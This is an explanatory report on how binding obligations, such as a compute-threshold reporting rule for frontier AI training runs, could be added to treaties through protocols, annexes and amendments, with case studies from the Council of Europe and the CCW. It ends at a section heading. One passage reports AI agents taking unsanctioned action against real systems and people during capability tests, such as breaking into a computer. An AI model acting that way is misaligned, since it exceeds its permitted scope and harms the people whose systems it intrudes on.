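# Adding binding protocols to international AI agreements without renegotiating the treaty

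## How a treaty can gain new obligations after it is signed

A treaty is an agreement that binds states under international law. Most treaties outlive the circumstances in which they were written, so drafters usually include a procedure for adding or changing obligations. The ordinary procedure is slow because each state has to approve each change separately, and states have set up quicker ones for ozone-depleting chemicals, shipping and disease control. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually those trained with the most computation. It presents the same problem because a rule written for current models may not fit those released a year later.

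A framework convention is a treaty designed to be added to later. It sets aims, principles and institutions, and leaves the specific duties to protocols, which are separate treaties attached to it. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of what such a convention for AI might look like, Villalobos and Maas describe a two-step process in which states accept loosely specified obligations and fill them in afterwards. They also observe that most proposals for international AI institutions skip the details of treaty design, which determine whether the second step succeeds.

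### From draft to binding duty

Suppose that thirty states want early warning of very large training runs. Under the rule they have in mind, a developer must tell its own government before starting any run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and that government must pass the report to the others. FLOP here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, the measure used in most proposed limits. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold above which California's Senate Bill 53 treats a model as a frontier model.

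Diplomats, often with technical experts, first draft the rule, which does not yet bind anyone. They have to settle what counts as a single training run, whether later fine-tuning adds to the total, and how far in advance a run must be reported.

Adoption is the decision that fixes the text, and by itself it usually binds no state. The default rules for adoption, and for most of what follows, are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 9, every state that took part in drafting must agree to the text, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority picks a different rule. Many negotiations instead work by consensus, without a vote, so any one state can block the text by objecting.

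To be bound by a treaty, a state has to express its consent. Typically a minister signs, and the government obtains whatever approval its constitution requires (often a vote in parliament), then deposits an instrument of ratification with the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Article 11 also allows acceptance, approval, accession, signature alone, or any other means on which the states agree, and this last option is especially important. Under Article 18, a state that has signed but not yet ratified has only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime.

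A treaty starts to bind the states that have consented to it when it enters into force. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention leaves that date to the treaty's own terms, which usually set an entry-into-force threshold such as a number of ratifications. If the drafters set no threshold and the states agree on nothing else, the treaty enters into force only after every negotiating state has consented to be bound, so one reluctant government among the thirty could hold up the reporting rule indefinitely. Even a modest threshold can take years to reach. The Vienna Convention itself needed 35 ratifications or accessions, and it entered into force in January 1980, more than ten years after a conference adopted it in May 1969.

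Article 25 lets states avoid the delay by applying a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can normally stop by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Provisional obligations are binding. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 an arbitral tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos because it found that Russia had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally.

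The reporting rule binds governments, so a company has to file a report only once national law requires it to.

### What happens when only some parties accept a change

Suppose that two years later developers can do with 10²⁵ FLOP what used to take 10²⁶, and most of the thirty states want to lower the figure to match. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, but that agreement is itself a treaty, so the states must repeat the whole sequence of drafting, adoption, consent and entry into force. Article 40 protects the other states by requiring those proposing the change to notify them all, and by giving each a right to take part in deciding what to do about the proposal and in negotiating the amendment.

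Article 40 also provides that an amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it, and this rule causes most of the trouble. It follows from the basic principle that a treaty creates obligations only for states that consent to it. If a party ratified a duty to report at 10²⁶, the other twenty-nine cannot bind it to report at 10²⁵ without its agreement.

The result is two versions of the treaty in force at once. If states A and B accept the lower figure and state C does not, A and B owe each other reports on every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The old figure still applies between C and each of them, so C does not have to tell them when one of its developers carries out a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If state D joins after the amendment has entered into force, it is bound by the new figure towards A and B and the old one towards C, unless it expresses a different intention. Lawyers can manage two versions,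 but after four or five amendments with different sets of parties, it becomes hard to tell which obligations each state has towards the others.

Under Article 41, two or more parties can also modify the treaty between themselves, without proposing the change to the rest, if the treaty allows it. If the treaty does not forbid it, they can still do so as long as the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. They normally have to notify the others. A and B could therefore agree to report to each other at 10²⁴, but they probably could not agree to excuse each other's developers from reporting altogether, because C relies on those reports too.

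China has been a party to the Vienna Convention since 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it, though American officials have long treated much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. This difference has limited effect on an AI agreement because the drafters can replace most of the convention's default rules.

### The routes for adding or changing an obligation

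In the table below, the conference of the parties is the regular meeting of a treaty's member states, with whatever powers the treaty gives it. An annex is a section attached to the treaty, often a technical list.

| Route | What happens | When the state consents | What a state that disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New protocol | States conclude a separate treaty attached to the first | When it ratifies the protocol | Stay out of the protocol |
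| Amendment | States change the text of the treaty | Normally when it ratifies the amendment | Normally keep to the old text |
| Annex change | The conference of the parties changes a list or figure in an annex | Often when it joins the treaty | Often opt out before a deadline |
| Majority adjustment | The conference tightens an existing limit by vote | When it joins the treaty | Comply, or leave the treaty |
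| Tacit acceptance | A change counts as accepted unless enough states object in time | When it joins the treaty, and again by staying silent | Object before the deadline |
| Change by a technical body | Experts or officials reset a technical value | When it joins the treaty | Use any appeal or override in the treaty |
| Interpretive decision | The parties agree on what existing words mean | When it joins the treaty, and again when it agrees to the reading | Withhold its agreement |

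The rows overlap somewhat because an annex is part of a treaty, while majority adjustment and tacit acceptance are ways of deciding on changes. A treaty may let states change an annex by either method. The term "adjustment" comes from the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, where it covers stricter limits on a substance that the parties already control. Several of these routes can include an opt-out, which lets a single state reject a change and not be bound by it. The effect of an objection under tacit acceptance also varies by treaty. Under some treaties, an objection exempts only the state that makes it, while under others, enough objections stop the change for everyone.

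An amendment can also bind states that have not ratified it. Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, an amendment binds every member once two-thirds of the General Assembly have adopted it and two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it.

An interpretive decision is the least conspicuous route and can change the least. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of the parties' later agreements about its meaning. The thirty states could agree, for instance, that "training run" includes reinforcement learning done after the initial training, and some projects would then exceed the threshold with no change to the text. But the states could not interpret 10²⁶ to mean 10²⁵. Nor is a majority enough to adopt an interpretation, at least where the treaty gives it no power to issue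 binding ones. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions of the whaling commission as an agreed interpretation because many had passed without the support of all the parties, Japan in particular.

### Consent in advance

Under the standard legal view, majority votes and silent acceptance are consistent with the principle that a state's obligations come from its own consent, because the state agreed to those procedures when it joined the treaty. Article 11 lets states agree on any means of expressing consent, and the amendment rules in Article 40 apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides". Suppose the thirty states had put the figure in an annex, with a clause allowing three-quarters of the parties to change it for everyone. A state that ratified the treaty would also have ratified that clause. If the conference later voted for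 10²⁵, a state that voted against would still have to comply.

The state agreed to a procedure without knowing its results, and that agreement both justifies the conference's power and limits it. A clause on changing the compute threshold covers a move from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, but not a vote that developers must obtain a licence before training. No party gave the conference power to create that duty, so a dissenting state could fairly argue that the vote has no legal effect on it. A cut to 10²² is harder to judge. The wording of the clause allows it, but it would cover runs that a university group can afford, which is hardly what the parties had in mind when they joined a treaty about the largest models. Drafters can avoid that dispute by writing a permitted range into the treaty itself, which only a full amendment can change.

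The procedure can also return some control to each state by requiring a larger voting majority, setting a long notice period or allowing opt-outs. Each of these concessions gives up some of the speed or uniformity that made the procedure attractive.

### The dispute over easier procedures

Supporters of easier procedures argue that ratification is too slow for AI. Compute thresholds are used to approximate capability, and they become less accurate as developers learn to get more out of the same computation. If the parties take five years to ratify a new threshold, it may well no longer cover the right models. The governments whose ratification matters most also have the most reason to delay, because their companies would have to report more.

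Critics object that agreeing to a procedure is weaker consent than agreeing to a rule. A parliament that approves an annex clause in 2027 cannot know what figure a conference will choose in 2032, and it may get no second vote. A cautious government can protect itself by staying out of the treaty or by insisting on vaguer, weaker duties from the start. Weaker duties are also damaging, because a quick procedure for tightening a duty is of little use if the original duty requires almost nothing. Villalobos and Maas note that many framework conventions have turned out ineffective, and they expect the same of an AI convention unless it contains strong, specific obligations on matters where states already agree.

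The objection is especially strong for frontier AI because developers in the United States and China build most of the models, as Schwab and colleagues note. If a treaty had thirty parties with one vote each, the twenty-eight without a frontier developer could lower a threshold that in practice burdens only the other two. Those two could demand a veto, or a double majority that includes them. Granting this would probably persuade them to join, but it would also let either one block any change to the threshold. An opt-out has a similar flaw, since the state most likely to use it is the one whose training runs the others want to know about.

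The objection seems weakest for changes to numbers in a scheme whose purpose the parties share, and strongest for new kinds of duty. Lowering a reporting threshold means some extra paperwork for developers and some loss of secrecy for governments, but a lower cap on training could end a company's main project. It is hard to imagine either leading state letting a vote it might lose decide that.

### Binding rules on frontier AI in late 2026

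As of the end of November 2026, no treaty requires states to report or limit the training of frontier models. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, and talks on autonomous weapons continue under a consensus rule, but neither has produced an obligation tied to training compute. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said at the UN meetings in Geneva in July that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE called a treaty before the next UN dialogue in 2027 "difficult".

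National law also contains few binding rules. Schwab and colleagues surveyed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The survey leaves out the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, but it suggests that a reporting treaty would have little binding national law to build on elsewhere.

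The main new instrument in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September. "Super intelligence", or SI, is his administration's term for AI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that it is legally unenforceable. Because the other signatories are companies, the accord is not a treaty, and none of the routes in the table could add an obligation to it.

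The dialogue between the United States and China is at least between states. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares the two official statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel.

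The planned US-China AI incident channel would need much the same parts as the reporting rule for training runs. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. That threshold would also need updating, as with the rule for training runs.

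Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account is looser. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither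 government has explained how it would work in practice.

An unwritten agreement can bind states in principle. The Vienna Convention's own rules cover written agreements, but Article 3 preserves the legal force of unwritten ones. The states must have intended to bind themselves, and it helps if they describe the same commitment. On the public record, the Shenzhen understanding looks like a political statement. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP, as reported in The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

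The talks have a more regular schedule. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first round in September, and that the two sides set the next for 27 November. Bessent's stated aims included exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

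## The Council of Europe's AI convention and the protocols it could carry

The first treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Lawyers often call it CETS 225, after its number in the Council's treaty series. The preamble allows for "further instruments to address specific issues" (Council of Europe, 2024), which suggests the drafters had protocols in mind.

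### What the convention covers

Article 3 requires parties to apply the convention to public authorities that develop or use AI, and to companies acting on their behalf. The rules are looser for all other companies, and therefore for most of what frontier developers do. A party must address the risks these companies create, but it can do so either by applying the convention's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. Voluntary measures can count as appropriate, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

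This choice was a compromise. Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, found that American officials had pushed for a treaty limited to public uses of AI, partly because Congress had not settled how to regulate companies. The European Commission and many EU governments accepted a looser text in the hope that more states would join. They gave up little at home, since the EU's AI Act would bind companies there anyway. Civil society groups such as Access Now warned that the result might be a declaration of principles with little binding force.

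Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention's page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three declarations on private companies. Norway will apply the convention's main obligations to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures instead.

The convention also leaves a lot of room for national security. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its security interests, whoever carries them out, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It covers an AI system with both civilian and security uses to the extent that its purpose is civilian, but gives no outside body the power to decide which purposes are civilian. If a government described its largest training runs as a security matter, the most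 the other parties could do under Article 29 is negotiate with it or propose some other peaceful way to settle the dispute.

### Whether it reaches the training of a model

The convention applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, and the explanatory report lists model building and fine-tuning among those activities. But Article 3 exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", which seems to describe a frontier model during its training run. Once the developer releases the model, the system should in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development. That is too late for a rule like the thirty states' reporting duty, which is meant to notify other governments before a run starts.

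But the exemption does not cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer plausibly interferes with that person's privacy, so the convention could well apply to some tests before release. It is less clear whether the convention applies when a developer gives a model only to its own staff, because it does not define "made available for use" and a government could argue either way.

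Article 25 is probably more useful for a reporting rule. It requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", on AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. Article 3 preserves this duty even where the research exemption applies. A protocol could therefore add a compute threshold and a deadline to this existing but very vague obligation.

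A protocol on testing models before release would have a similar starting point, because Article 16 already calls for such testing "where appropriate". A protocol capping training would have much less to build on. Parties must consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but training a model is hard to describe as a use of AI.

None of this strictly limits what a protocol could contain, because it would be a separate treaty whose parties could agree to cover training despite the exemption in Article 3. The Council of Europe's own remit is a harder limit. Its founding statute excludes national defence, so a protocol couldn't cover a training run for a defence ministry. Its mandate also centres on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and a protocol about dangerous capabilities would have to fit within that mandate. This seems manageable, since governments already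 have duties to protect life, and the Council has interpreted its mandate generously before, with treaties on safety at football matches and on co-producing drama and other series.

### Who has joined so far

The convention is not in force. Under Article 30, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period.

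Only the EU has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026), and Overheid.nl still listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October. The convention cannot have entered into force in 2025, as some websites state, because the first ratification came in May 2026.

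The EU's ratification counts toward the five required but not toward the three that must come from Council members, because the EU is not a member. The EU joined on behalf of its 27 countries, none of which has signed separately, so well over half of the Council's members have supplied a single ratification. As things stand, the three will have to come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. If three of the fifteen and one more signatory ratified in mid-December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

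### How the parties can change the text

Once the convention is in force, it will have a fairly weak conference of the parties. The conference can discuss additions, propose amendments and recommend how to interpret the text. Its recommendations are not binding, although according to the explanatory report the parties should take them into account in good faith. For example, it could recommend that giving a model to a developer's own staff should count as making it "available for use". If every party agreed, there would be good grounds to read the treaty that way. But the conference cannot create obligations by vote, and the convention has no annex for it to update.

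A party, the conference or the Committee of Ministers can propose an amendment. The Committee consists of the foreign ministers of the 46 member states or their deputies. The conference gives its opinion on proposals from a party or the Committee, and the Committee decides whether to approve the text. Under Article 28, the amendment enters into force on the thirtieth day after every party has accepted it.

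The AI convention's amendment procedure is stricter than the Vienna Convention's default, which lets the states that accept an amendment apply it among themselves. Under the AI convention, one party can hold up a change for all the others by doing nothing. The drafters wanted the convention to develop uniformly, and they meant the procedure mainly for minor technical and procedural changes, with amending protocols for major ones. A party that dislikes where the treaty is going can leave with three to four months' notice.

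### How a frontier AI protocol would come about

An amending protocol changes the convention itself, whereas an additional protocol binds only the states that join it and so better suits a reporting rule that some parties will refuse.

The Committee of Ministers would start the process by giving a committee of experts a mandate. For the convention, it set up one committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty was feasible, and a second, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in 2022 to negotiate the text. Hoxtell describes how Commission officials then slowed the talks until EU governments had given them negotiating instructions, so serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. By March 2024 the Committee of Ministers had a draft to send to the organisation's parliamentarians, as letters published by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2024) show, and it adopted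 the text that May. The whole project took nearly five years, including about a year of main bargaining.

The Committee of Ministers would also adopt the protocol. Its voting rules require two-thirds of the votes cast, and a majority of all members, to open a treaty for signature. If all 46 members voted, 31 votes would be needed, so the 27 EU governments would need only four others. States outside the organisation can take part in the negotiations but have no vote. The United States still had a great deal of influence over the convention because the Europeans wanted it to sign.

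The convention does not set an entry-into-force threshold for protocols, so the drafters of each protocol would have to choose one, as well as decide who may join. They could copy the convention's own threshold of five ratifications, including three from Council member states. Council protocols are usually open only to states that are already parties to the main treaty or that ratify both together. Under that rule, only the EU could join an AI protocol today without also ratifying the convention, because it is the convention's only party.

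There is little sign that anyone is about to begin work on a protocol. The AI news for September and October 2026 on the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page is mostly about workers, discrimination and education.

### How earlier protocols fared

The Council's earlier protocols give some idea of how long the last stage might take. A Council of Europe treaty list gives the dates for Protocol 16 and the terrorism protocol.

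| Protocol | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First protocol to the Budapest Convention, on racist material online | January 2003 | 5 | March 2006 |
| Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights | May 2004 | All parties | June 2010 |
| Protocol 14 bis to the same convention | May 2009 | 3 | October 2009 |
| Protocol 16 to the same convention, on advisory opinions | October 2013 | 10 | August 2018 |
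| Additional protocol on the prevention of terrorism | October 2015 | 6, including 4 member states | July 2017 |
| Protocol amending data protection Convention 108 | October 2018 | All parties, or 38 after five years | Not by the start of 2025 |
| Second protocol to the Budapest Convention, on electronic evidence | May 2022 | 5 | Not by the start of 2025 |

The second protocol to the Budapest Convention, the Council's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, is probably the closest model for a frontier AI protocol. Among other things, it lets investigators in one country request a subscriber's details directly from a service provider in another. The parties began drafting it in September 2017, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the text in November 2021. It enters into force once any five parties ratify it. At the start of 2025, more than two and a half years after it opened for signature, more than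 forty states had signed it but only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

So a low ratification threshold does not guarantee speed. Many governments had to change their laws before they could ratify, because the protocol affects what companies must hand over and how states protect personal data. EU countries also needed the EU's authorisation first. A frontier AI protocol would face the same difficulty, since its reporting rule also depends on national law.

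High ratification thresholds cause a different kind of delay. Convention 108, the Council's 1981 treaty on data protection, has 55 parties, and the Council agreed a protocol to modernise it in 2018. Because the protocol rewrites the convention, the drafters wanted all the parties to move together and required every one to ratify. As a fallback, they allowed 38 ratifications to bring the new text into force from October 2023 among the states that had accepted it. By the start of 2025 the protocol had a little over thirty. Without the fallback, any one party could block the protocol by not ratifying, including Russia, which stayed in Convention 108 after the Council expelled it in 2022.

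Russia had already shown that one state can hold up a protocol under a unanimity rule. Protocol 14 was meant to help the European Court of Human Rights deal with its backlog, partly by letting a single judge reject clearly inadmissible applications. Every other member had ratified it by late 2006, but in December the Russian parliament refused. The backlog kept growing and reached about 120,000 applications by the end of 2009.

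In May 2009 the other governments opened Protocol 14 bis, which contained the most urgent procedural changes and needed only three ratifications, so it could take effect without Russia. It entered into force that October, and the court could then use the quicker procedures for applications against the states that had joined. The governments also agreed that a state could accept the same changes provisionally without ratifying 14 bis. Russia ratified Protocol 14 in February 2010. That protocol entered into force in June, and 14 bis lapsed.

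Protocol 14 bis took effect so quickly partly because it changed how a court worked and required almost nothing of national law. It could also apply to one state at a time, since a single judge could reject a complaint against Norway while complaints against Russia followed the old procedure. A reporting rule for training runs could work the same way. If one party blocked an amendment to the AI convention, the others could put the same rule in a separate protocol and start exchanging reports. A shared inspectorate with the right to enter data centres would be harder to set up this way, because it would have no access in the state that stayed out.

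If the Committee of Ministers gave a mandate in 2027 and the experts worked as fast as the Committee on Artificial Intelligence did, a frontier AI protocol might open for signature in 2029. At the pace of the second Budapest protocol, it would open in 2032. Judging by the Budapest protocols, ratification would then take perhaps two or three more years, and possibly longer. These dates are rough guesses, but any compute figure in the original draft would be badly out of date by the time the protocol was ratified. The drafters would do better to put the figure in an annex and give the protocol its own quicker procedure for changing it, which they can do because they need not copy Article 28.

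### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI states, is a party to the convention. The United States signed it under President Biden on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it, and China took no part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues report that, on published estimates, even the French company Mistral had not trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2026. A reporting protocol between the EU, Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Ukraine could therefore meet a threshold of five ratifications and produce no reports. Britain would add more because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's American parent company can train models elsewhere.

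Supporters of the Council route can answer that its treaties are open to states outside Europe. The eleven non-members that negotiated the AI convention can ratify it, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed. The Budapest Convention has more than 75 parties from several continents. The United States has been a party since 2007, so a European venue does not by itself prevent US participation.

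The Budapest Convention gave American investigators help with cases abroad and required little change in American law. The United States has never joined the convention's first protocol, on racist material, because the Constitution protects free speech. A frontier AI protocol, by contrast, would put most of its burden on American companies, and the United States could stay out of it even after ratifying the main AI convention. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument by the analyst Anton Leicht that international instruments cannot bind a federal government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. The current administration's hostility to international AI rules fits that view, though a later administration might be more open to them.

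China would find it even harder to join. A state that did not help negotiate the convention can join only after it enters into force, and only if all existing parties consent to inviting it. The preamble refers to co-operation with states that "share the same values", and Hoxtell reports that the Biden administration saw the treaty partly as a tool in its rivalry with China. China also has little reason to seek an invitation. It and Russia stayed out of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and backed a United Nations treaty instead, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

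African and most Asian governments also had little part in the text. Schwab and colleagues point out that five of the eleven outside negotiators were Latin American and none was African, and that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the drafting committee only in 2025, after it had finished its work on the convention.

A protocol that neither leading state joined could still affect their companies through the markets where they sell. The parties could require any developer that offers a frontier model to their citizens to report how it trained and tested that model, wherever the training took place. If the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada joined, companies that refused could lose many customers. Leicht doubts this kind of leverage still works, and points to the delays in applying the EU's AI Act. The requirement would also cover a model only if its developer wanted to sell it in those countries.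 To get notice before a training run starts, the parties would still need the co-operation of the government where the run takes place.

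## Autonomous weapons: a protocol system that needs consensus

The Council of Europe has not yet attempted a protocol on AI, but the parties to an older treaty have been working towards one for more than a decade. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Since 2014 its parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that a person may make every targeting decision for a remotely operated drone, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. The talks still give some idea of the resistance that a protocol on frontier models would meet, because the states most reluctant to accept a protocol include leading developers of military AI.

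### How the CCW adds a protocol

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) has eleven articles, and its bans and restrictions are in separate protocols that states choose among. Under Article 4, a state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can accept others at any time. Under Article 5, a protocol enters into force six months after any twenty states have consented to it. Article 7 keeps states that have accepted a protocol bound by it towards each other, even in a war that also involves a state that has not accepted it.

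The parties usually set up a group of governmental experts to prepare a text. Any party can take part, and the members speak for their governments, so the group works more like a negotiation among diplomats and military lawyers than a scientific panel. It reports to the parties' annual meeting or to the review conference they hold every five years. Both the group and the parties decide by consensus.

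The consensus rule comes from practice, not from the text of the convention. Article 8 requires only that states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". The conference that wrote the CCW adopted it by consensus, and the parties have continued to use consensus at their own meetings. If a majority of the parties (65 of 128) supports a proposal for a new protocol, Article 8 also requires the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference to negotiate it and invite every state.

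The parties have used the system several times since 1980. A guide for governments thinking of joining, the ICRC's *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, lists two new protocols and two amendments, all now in force. (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

| Text | Adopted | Entered into force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, with protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and incendiary weapons | October 1980 | December 1983 | 3 years 2 months |
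| Protocol IV, on blinding lasers | October 1995 | July 1998 | 2 years 9 months |
| Amended Protocol II, on mines | May 1996 | December 1998 | 2 years 7 months |
| Amendment extending the convention to civil wars | December 2001 | May 2004 | 2 years 5 months |
| Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war | November 2003 | November 2006 | 3 years |

The last stage, then, is fairly predictable and takes about two and a half to three years. Adoption is the hard part, and the parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

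### Blinding lasers, 1986 to 1998

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC held expert meetings on it from 1989 to 1991. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly because of landmines. A group of governmental experts prepared for it between February 1994 and January 1995, and Sweden pressed them to include a laser protocol. The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995 and adopted Protocol IV on 13 October. According to the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, the protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, about four and a half years after the governmental experts first met. It has since gained more than a hundred parties.

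Agreement came fairly easily because no army relied on these weapons yet. The United States had been developing portable laser systems, but it changed its policy a few weeks before the conference and supported a ban. The ban was also narrow. The UN disarmament office's summary, *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, describes it as covering the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness". Armies can still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs, even if the beams sometimes injure someone's eyes. The protocol also has no inspections, so governments gave up very little by accepting it.

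It is probably too late to repeat this with autonomous weapons. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. Limits on frontier models would also come late, since the leading developers already depend on very large training runs.

### Cluster munitions, 2006 to 2011

Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. At the CCW review conference in Geneva in November 2006, a group of states sought a mandate to negotiate a treaty on these weapons but could not get consensus. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo, where they began work in February 2007. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a full ban, in Dublin in May 2008, and it entered into force in August 2010.

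The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all stayed out of that ban, and the CCW's parties kept negotiating a weaker protocol that might suit them. The draft put to the next review conference, in November 2011, would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep using many newer ones for up to twelve years. American officials argued that it would cover countries that were outside the Oslo treaty and held 85 to 90 percent of the world's stocks. About fifty states rejected the draft because it would have given legal approval to weapons that most of them had just banned, and the conference ended without a protocol.

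Supporters of strict rules can also use consensus to block an agreement, although people usually associate the tactic with reluctant military powers. In 2011, supporters of the stricter treaty used it to stop a rule that the United States was ready to accept. They may have been right that a weak protocol would have undermined the ban, but blocking it left the largest holders with no treaty limit on using cluster munitions. The same thing could happen with AI if one group of states concluded a strict treaty and then had to consider a looser one written to bring in the United States or China.

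### What the experts agreed on autonomous weapons

In 2013 the parties asked for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings between 2014 and 2016, and a formal group of governmental experts then took over. The December 2021 review conference only continued the discussions, as Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported.

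In 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task: to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about which they wanted could still work on the same text.

The group met for thirty days over three years. It worked mostly from a "rolling text" in which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals. At the start of the March 2026 session, WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted just over 40 states in favour of using that text in negotiations. By the end of the week, it counted over 70. The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September.

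The agreed elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is and call for control and human judgment to ensure that its use complies with the law of armed conflict. They also include measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on late changes, and that the group reached agreement by dropping references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil's delegate later complained that the text also failed to recognise an existing ban on weapons whose effects an army cannot anticipate or limit.

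### Who opposes a binding protocol

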